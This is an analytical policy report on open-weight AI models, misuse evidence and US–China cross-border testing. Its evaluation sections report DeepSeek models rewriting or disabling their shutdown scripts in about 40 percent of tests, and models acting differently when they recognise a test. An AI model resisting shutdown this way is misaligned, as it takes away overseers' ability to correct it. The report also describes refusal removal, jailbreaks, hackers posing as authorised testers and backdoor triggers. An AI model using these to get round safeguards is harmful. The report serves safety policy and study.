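The 41 percent in Loke and Casper's article comes from a spring report by Hugging Face (2026) and is the share of downloads over the previous year that went to Chinese models. It measures downloads, not the number of users or models, so a company that sets up a hundred servers may download the same file a hundred times. Hugging Face also attributes about half of all downloads to models by individuals and groups with no clear home country. Together, the two figures leave less than a tenth for American companies and everyone else, so they must cover different periods or sets of models.

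Another count gives China 44.2 percent of downloads and the United States 27.9 percent. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* explains that this count covers 2025 downloads of models in their first year, which favours whoever has released the most popular new models. Both counts put China first, and neither includes downloads from Chinese sites. That omission may partly explain why China's industry ministry reports a much larger total, more than 10 billion downloads worldwide.

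The number of Qwen derivatives, meaning models on Hugging Face built from a Qwen model, passed 170,000 in the autumn, up from more than 150,000 in August. Some are serious products, but many are compressed copies or student experiments. Of all the models on the site, 85.6 percent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The derivatives still show how quickly people modify a published model, which matters for any safeguard that depends on nobody changing the weights.

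Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led its rankings for 29 weeks, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). OpenRouter passes requests to models running on many companies' servers, so these figures measure use by people who don't download the models.

Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. A release rule that applied only to the most capable models would therefore leave nearly all of the open ecosystem unaffected. That should make the rule easier for both governments to accept, though the companies that make the largest models would still object.

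### What it takes to run Kimi K3

The memory each parameter needs depends on how precisely the computer stores it. At 16 bits, or two bytes, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each number to 8 bits halves this to 2.8 terabytes, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again to 1.4 terabytes. This rounding, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot's download is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the published version of K3 is already quantised.

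An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so they need 18 accelerators. The file as published needs 20, and an 8-bit version needs 35. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Since accelerators normally come in servers of eight, a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 accelerators. Nvidia's newer B300 has up to 288 gigabytes, so a single server of eight can hold the whole model.

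Only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, but the model uses different experts for each token, so the machine needs quick access to all of them. Someone could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the machine has to read 52 gigabytes of active parameters for every token. Memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second would allow at most about ten tokens a second, enough for one person asking questions. A fast solid-state drive that delivers 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token, which is too slow for almost anything.

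Rental prices vary with the supplier, the chip and the length of the contract. At an illustrative $3 per accelerator per hour, 24 accelerators would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. At twice that rate, a week of continuous use would cost about $24,000.

### Whether the hardware keeps such models out of the wrong hands

An engineer at Zhipu has argued that few people have the compute to do harm with models like these. This is true of owning the hardware for K3, since hardly anyone has three accelerator servers. But renting them costs $1,700 a day, which is an ordinary business expense. A criminal gang that extorts money from companies could pay that out of a single ransom, and would need to rent the servers only on the days it used them. Governments could regulate rental, because a hosting company can refuse a suspicious customer. However, a company that rents out bare machines does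 not normally see what its customers ask a model.

Many users don't even need to rent a machine. The weights are public, so any hosting company can run the model and charge by the token. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, so $100 buys more than 20 million. Z.ai can filter the requests it receives, but another host could offer the same model without filters, or a version that somebody has modified to remove its refusals.

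Smaller models weaken the claim further. The table gives the memory that the weights alone would fill at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Amazon Ergo | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
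| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 161 GB | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 (or a good gaming card) |

GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, but both solved 69 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test. GLM-5.3 fits on one server, which would cost $24 an hour to rent at $3 per accelerator. Users already prefer the smaller models. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times and the full GLM-5.3 94,403 times.

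Altering a model takes more hardware than running it, because training has to store extra numbers for each weight it changes. Some methods need less hardware because they leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. Companies outside China have retrained even the largest models. The American legal software company Harvey built its model Tenet on K3 and nearly doubled the number of legal assignments the model could complete in full. Most criminals have far less money than Harvey, but only one person has to remove a model's refusals and post the result. Everyone else then needs only enough hardware to run it.

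The engineer's claim is strongest for harm that depends on scale. Running thousands of copies of K3 to attack different networks around the clock would need a large data centre, and somebody would probably notice the expense. Asking ten questions about a pathogen takes almost no computing time. For smaller operations, the cost of hardware delays misuse more than it prevents it, and the delay can be short. V4.1-Flash overtook V4-Pro within a month of V4-Pro's official release, and the memory required fell from 800 gigabytes to 276. If the two governments used model size to decide which releases needed scrutiny, they would soon select the wrong ones.

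## How non-state actors could misuse downloaded models, and the evidence that they do

Criminals are using AI models to break into computer networks, and some have used DeepSeek's open-weight models. Most of the documented cases involve closed models such as Claude, perhaps partly because these leave more evidence behind. The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments, in which models helped novices a great deal with on-screen questions and much less with laboratory work.

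### From download to harm

To do harm with an open-weight model, a person has to obtain the weights, get past the refusals, add any skills or tools the job needs, and then act on a real network or in a real laboratory. The developer can't see how the model is used after the download, and other people usually get a chance to notice only at the last step.

Anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download published weights. Hugging Face can record the account or internet address behind a download, but a gang's download looks like anyone else's, and the gang can also get the file from another site. The only reliable way to keep a gang from obtaining the weights is not to publish them.

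Most users can easily get past a model's refusals, because others have already posted versions without them. To test what an attacker could do alone, OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests before its release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. A released model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do with it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but that figure is for the model as released, not a retrained copy.

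A sharing site can delete an uncensored version of a model but not the copies that people have already made. Hackers may not need an uncensored version, since the ordinary gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests, perhaps because the tasks looked like legitimate security work.

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. Hackers can download harnesses too, such as ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defences. Adding new knowledge to a model takes more resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, strong engineering skills and specialist data, which most criminals lack. But most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web,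 and a poorer attacker could do both. A company that rents out servers might notice a stream of attacks leaving its network.

The last step is the hardest to hide. An intruder leaves traces in the victim's logs, and someone making a pathogen has to buy equipment, order DNA and keep cells alive. Security teams, suppliers and police can intervene at this point whichever model the person used. Qi Haotian, in the Brookings essays on non-state actors, argues that AI design tools for biology are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to get across borders. If so, governments can reduce the danger by tightening laboratory oversight and controls on materials, without restricting the model.

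Fraud and disinformation leave fewer such openings, because the attacker only has to reach a person. A closed provider can put a hidden watermark in everything its model generates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that someone running a model at home can leave the watermark out. That makes fake videos and phishing messages harder for platforms to detect.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

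Marginal risk is the additional risk from releasing a model, given what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In a hypothetical example, novices try to answer 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. They answer 20 correctly with a search engine, 50 with last year's best open model, 60 with a new open model and 65 with the best closed model. The new open model adds 40 correct answers compared with the search engine, 10 compared with the older open model and none compared with the closed model.

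A developer who wants to publish a model has a reason to prefer the closed model as the baseline. That choice is fair only if a malicious user could get the same answers from the closed model with its filters on. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they could. In its experiment with closed models, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. But older open models are a sounder baseline, because a provider can tighten a closed model's filters at any time, while nobody can withdraw an open model.

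According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both. The first question set an absolute limit, so only the second depended on what other developers had published.

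Each release also becomes part of the baseline for later ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and concluded that it might add a little biological capability. Meta then compared its Code World Model with gpt-oss and other models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found the new model no more capable than the others and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. By November 2026 Reflection AI was comparing Beam's biology results with those of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, all much newer than the models OpenAI had used.

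If five releases in a row each add 10 points, each looks modest, but together they add 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increments can compound in this way, and for the same reason Wallace and colleagues say developers should also consider absolute risk. A strong release from either China or the United States makes the next one from the other country look less risky. Neither government can stop this buildup by applying a marginal test to its own developers, which gives the two a more specific reason to talk than the fact that model files cross borders.

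### Biological and chemical harm

In the biology part of their study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further on specialist questions while it used a web browser, then compared it with other models on four tests. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, but scored lower than o3 on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols but worse than human experts.

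SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. However, the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models in the same hostile way, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. They acknowledge that the results underestimate what the Chinese models could do at worst. The study therefore provides little evidence about the worst case for DeepSeek or Kimi, which matters more for a US–China dialogue.

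A model's test score doesn't measure how much it helps a person. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. One group used closed models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the other had only the internet. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices were not getting the most out of the models, which often did better still when they answered alone.

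The eight task sets included the four SecureBio tests on which the retrained gpt-oss had roughly matched o3, so a novice with a downloaded model could probably have got much of the same help even in 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work by 153 people with little experience of it. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block risky biology requests, so in that respect they resembled downloaded models.

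Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but chance could explain that difference. The group with AI also got further in most procedures before failing. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

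So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is reassuring about novices in the summer of 2025, but less so about people who already have laboratory skills, whom Hong and colleagues did not test, or about the models of late 2026. If open models lag closed ones by about four months, they had probably caught up with the models in this trial by the end of 2025.

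Neither experiment covered chemical weapons. OpenAI puts biological and chemical risk in one category, but all four main tests in its worst-case study concern biology. Reflection AI assessed Beam separately for chemical weapons and rated the risk as limited, but that is one developer's judgement of its own model. There is much less evidence on chemical risk than on biological risk.

### Tests of hacking ability

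Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to hack. They used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared program to find hidden text, and then tested the model on harder puzzles written for professionals. The training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and in simulated company networks all the models, including o3, failed every task unless they received hints. Most failures were general, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

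The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program can make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably can't, since hundreds of failures would attract attention.

These results date from August 2025 and no longer describe what models can do. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. The more recent evidence comes from real attacks. It shows what hackers did with AI, but there is no comparison group to show what they would have managed without it.

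### Open-weight models in real attacks

The clearest report about open-weight models comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, describes four previously unknown groups active between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Their targets included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups relied largely on Claude but also used versions of DeepSeek's models. They often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing.

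CrowdStrike could identify the models because all four groups had left their own servers open to the internet. That is better evidence than a guess from the style of an attack, but it doesn't establish that the groups downloaded the models. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, and it could in principle detect hackers who use the API and cut them off. Publishing the weights contributed to an attack only if the hackers ran the model themselves or used another host.

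Two of the groups had simple harnesses and less technical skill but still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running more attacks was the token budget, not the engineering, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). If that is right, open-weight models could matter to criminals as much for their low price as for their missing safeguards.

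Often nobody can identify the model an attacker used. In September a member of the 3AM ransomware operation broke into a group of British schools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a study for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers from the intruder's timing that a model did part of the work. After an error, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was one word or a complete rewrite. A person would have needed longer for the rewrite. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not tell which model this was or whether it ran locally.

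The largest attacks attributed to DeepSeek users involve groups linked to the Chinese state. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described one such group, which combined ARTEX AI agents with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and conducted extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a server that the attackers had intermittently exposed. Neither its report nor the press coverage cited confirmation from a government or a victim. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled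 their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware.

These cases provide little evidence about criminals or terrorists, but they would complicate a dialogue about those groups. American officials may hesitate to tell Beijing how they catch hackers who use DeepSeek if some of those hackers work for Beijing.

### The record for closed models

The known misuse of closed models is more extensive. In 2025 someone manipulated Claude into attacking 17 companies almost autonomously, according to Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime. VentureBeat reports that a breach of Mexican government systems, also involving Claude, exposed 195 million taxpayer records. It adds that a small group of Russian-speaking hackers used commercial AI tools to get through more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks.

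Anthropic investigated the Mexican breach and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running downloaded weights. The ban still came too late to protect the taxpayers, so a provider that can see its users can limit repeat attacks more reliably than it can prevent the first one.

Other sources also suggest that criminals favor closed models. CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more than other models (reported in Tech Brew, 2026), although people may discuss a famous product more than they use it. Cisco's security researchers studied prompts that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reported that the hackers relied mostly on closed models. But Cisco's own account, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), explains that the logs came from machines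 running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and that the analysis concerns cloud-based AI. Such a collection would contain few traces of locally run models.

Hackers have good reasons to prefer closed models, which are stronger and don't require them to have their own hardware. But hackers who use closed models are easier to catch, because the provider keeps records. The share of attacks that depend on downloaded weights is therefore unknown and probably larger than the documented cases suggest.

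None of these reports establishes that a non-state group has used a downloaded model to cause mass casualties or to shut down a power grid or banking system. *Beyond the Binary* likewise found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The most capable open models have been available for only a few months, which is little time to judge them.

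### How much open weights help defenders

Supporters of open release reply that defenders can use the same models. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own servers to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to an outside company, and no provider can refuse the work or close the account. This matters most to organisations outside the small group that received Mythos, including every organisation in China.

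There is good evidence that AI can help with such work. Singer notes that Mythos and GPT-5.5 found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Both models are closed, so this supports the case for open weights only indirectly, by showing what defenders could do once open models are as capable. ARTEX, an open penetration-testing tool, is a more direct example. Security teams use such tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, but Vapor Panda used ARTEX to carry out attacks.

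Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on which models are public. They can test their own systems hundreds of times without having to hide. Security specialists interviewed in Johnson's (2026) *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* argue that established controls can largely contain the risk. The attack on the British schools partly supports this view. The intruder mostly used ordinary Windows tools and linked the schools' networks by setting up new trust relationships between them, a rare event that Baciu says is easy to detect. But the schools were still breached, and many small organisations have nobody to watch for security alerts.

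The argument that open models help defenders is weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes months to develop and people have to receive it one by one. An open model that helps attackers and defenders equally could therefore be acceptable in cybersecurity but too dangerous in biology.

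## What each side can check in the other's models

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has downloaded and tested several Chinese open-weight models, and its results are fairly reliable. Such tests measure what a published model can do but show little about how the developer made it. The results also usually come too late for anyone to withdraw the weights.

### The steps of a cross-border evaluation

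Loke and Casper wrote in The Wire China that checking open-weight models takes "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure" between countries. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai in Beijing. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. Z.ai therefore could not see the test questions, or recognise the testers and give them a more cautious version of the model.

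A tester also has to know that it has the right file. The usual check is a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Two laboratories whose files have the same hash have the same model. They also need to agree on how precisely to store the weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version. To check that neither the rounding nor its settings had made the model perform worse, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and reproduced the results.

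The tester then runs the agreed tests without external guardrails, which is easy with an open model. With a closed model, the company normally has to switch the guardrails off. CAISI had versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without them for its capability tests, but a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to get the same access.

Guardrail-free testing leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a low score may mean the model declined a task it could have done. To find out, the tester has to fine-tune the model and test it again. Z.ai and the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI call this step necessary in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst the weights can do. CAISI skipped this step with GLM-5.2 and tested no version of the model with its refusals removed.

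Fine-tuning would probably be the most awkward step for the two governments to negotiate. A laboratory that trains a model to help with pathogens has made a dangerous model, and its work looks to outsiders much like preparation for misuse. The two sides would have to agree on how many examples and how much computing time a tester may use, and what happens to the altered weights afterwards.

CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then scales the result so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by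 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. A single score can hide an unusually high ability at something dangerous. CAISI partly avoids this in the GLM-5.2 report by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

Finally, the tester publishes its scores and settings. The other country can then repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but not those that use private ones, which are often more informative.

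### What CAISI and its British counterpart found

In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. That November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model.

Estimates of V4 Pro's capability depend on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's figures showed the model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. PortBench is probably the better guide because developers can't train on it, but outsiders can't verify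 the scores.

Tests of GLM-5.2 give the best evidence that separate laboratories can agree on a model's abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same match on AISI's own set of 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The two institutes are allies and share testing software, so American and Chinese laboratories might agree less readily.

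GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before its weights were public, and on 23 July published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the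 whole attack in one of its ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The K3 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report from the same month gives it 21.4 percent. A small change in setup could explain the difference. If scores for the same weights can vary that much within weeks, the two governments shouldn't base a rule on a margin of a few points.

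### Whether American tests serve competition

Chinese commentators often treat American safety findings as a weapon in US–China competition. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security. The Huxiu introduction says that the report's "security threats" are used to lobby Washington to suppress China, and that American hawks don't want Chinese companies to squeeze out American ones.

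That complaint is about a think tank, but a similar one could easily be made about CAISI because of its mandate. CAISI has to assess "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, and it describes itself as a key part of efforts to "advance American leadership in AI". A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publicise a result that made American models look bad.

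CAISI's methods and its reporting of favorable results are the best reply to any suspicion that it set out to discredit Chinese models. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reported that no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent.

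Two of the comparisons are more open to criticism. When CAISI tested safeguards, the American models ran with their companies' filters and the Chinese models ran without any. This reflects how people would use them, but it compares a whole service with a bare model. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would have been a fairer comparison. The K3 comparison did not name its American models, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat only the K3 half. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test where "top, unnamed US models" averaged 76.2.

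### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Chinese organisations now also test Chinese models, which weakens the objection that only competitors find fault with them. The least informative example is a government-affiliated institute's test of 15 open coding models, which Loke and Casper mention in The Wire China without naming the institute or giving its results. The test still shows that a body close to the Chinese government considers the misuse of open models worth measuring.

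Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 25 November, is much more detailed. DeepSeek commissioned it and paid a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia designed the tests and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

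In tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure matters more for someone who downloads the weights. Resistance to shutdown is closer to "unexpected behaviour", one of the other subjects reported before the May summit, than to misuse by criminals. The jailbreak results are more relevant to misuse. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past the safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology.

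Concordia also found that V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In all five areas tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. These results broadly match CAISI's assessment that V4 Pro is capable but some way behind the frontier, although CAISI tested the April version. Because Concordia is a Beijing consultancy working for DeepSeek, its similar conclusion is better evidence against the charge of American bias than anything CAISI could write about itself.

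But Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, so its results don't establish what the model would do after fine-tuning. Under the framework that Concordia and Z.ai set out the same month, a full audit of an open-weight model requires access to its weights and internal states.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 in 34 evaluations through the public API, with no money or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's 39 percent is not good evidence for Concordia's similar figure of 40 percent, because the two groups tested different models under different conditions. Any agreed test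 would have to specify the exact wording of its instructions, since a single instruction changed Fangcun's result so much.

Both governments can test China's best open models, but America's best models are closed, and only Washington has privileged access to them. China can inspect gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo as freely as CAISI inspects GLM-5.2, but not Mythos, the model that frightened officials in May. Loke and Casper are right that verification needs little trust, but under current release policies it exposes China's strongest models more than America's.

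### What the weights do not reveal

Nobody can read a list of training texts out of a model's weights. A tester can look for hints, such as suspiciously good scores on an old public benchmark, but these rarely prove what the model was trained on. It is therefore hard to confirm or refute by inspection the American accusation that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American models. Any promise to leave dangerous biology out of the training data is also hard to verify, since a model that answers badly may lack the knowledge or may have learned not to reveal it.

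The weights also contain no record of the tests a developer ran before release. If an agreement required developers to test for pathogen design, a foreign laboratory could repeat the test on the published model but would need documents to tell whether the developer had ever done it. Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that, under the policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, each model card will summarise the evaluation results, including those of outside testers, and the reasons for release. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from a red line, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Foreign governments would therefore see DeepSeek's conclusion but not the full analysis behind it.

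Hidden behaviour is even harder to check. A developer, or someone who had tampered with the training data, could make a model write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a laboratory that tried a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Testers can search more efficiently, and having the weights lets them examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, but they still cannot prove that no trigger exists. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and Chinese officials could make the same point about American models.

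Even without a deliberate trigger, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests and advised caution about the results, and Fangcun noticed it too. The true rate could be lower than 40 percent if the model treated the scenario as a game, or higher if it behaved better because it recognised the test. More testing of the same sort would not settle which, because it would still only measure how the model behaves in tests.

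Inspection covers only the models that developers publish. A company could release a harmless model and keep a much more dangerous one for its own use or its government's, and nobody abroad would learn about the second by inspecting the first. This is tolerable in an agreement about publishing weights, because criminals can't get an unreleased model unless someone steals or leaks it. The gap would be serious if red lines for closed models came later, as Loke and Casper hope they might.

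### Why checking usually comes too late

Most of these results became public after the model did.

| Model | Tester | Access | Model released | Results public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, first version | CAISI | own servers | April | 1 May |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | downloaded weights | 16 June | 17 July |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | hosted model | 16 July (weights 27 July) | 23 July |
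| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | Concordia AI | API | 13 August | 25 November |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Fangcun AI | API | 17 October | 28 October |

CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and its parent agency, NIST, published it nine days later (NIST, 2026). Concordia's report came fifteen weeks after the official release of V4-Pro. By then, DeepSeek had already started sending V4-Pro's traffic to a newer model.

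Faster testing would help only a little. According to Huxiu, the Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. A model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would have about 300,000 downloads by then. Unlike an arms inspector, who can demand the destruction of a forbidden missile, a laboratory that finds a published model over a red line can only warn people.

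The warning still has some value. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and testing a new open model promptly shows them how much of that time is left. Developers who expect foreign laboratories to examine their models also have a reason to be careful, especially if a bad result would lose them customers. This incentive is strongest for companies that plan to release more models, but it does little to prevent a single disastrous release by a company that misjudged its own model.

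K3 was the exception, because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. The British and American institutes published their results four days before the weights were due, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule. Neither institute could stop the release, and their finding that K3 was well below the frontier gave Moonshot little reason to wait. The hosting arrangements also meant that the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. AISI planned to wait for the weights before running its standard comparison.

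### Testing before release, and the trust it requires

An agreement could turn Moonshot's eleven days into a fixed interval in which anyone may test the hosted model before the weights are published. Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings before opening the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. With a thirty-day interval, a developer would lose some momentum, but neither government would have to hand over anything secret. Testers could not fine-tune a hosted model, though, and a developer might host a more cautious version than the one it later published. To detect a switch, testers could save their questions and the model's answers, then repeat a sample of the questions on the downloaded weights. They would find out only after the release, but few companies would want to be caught.

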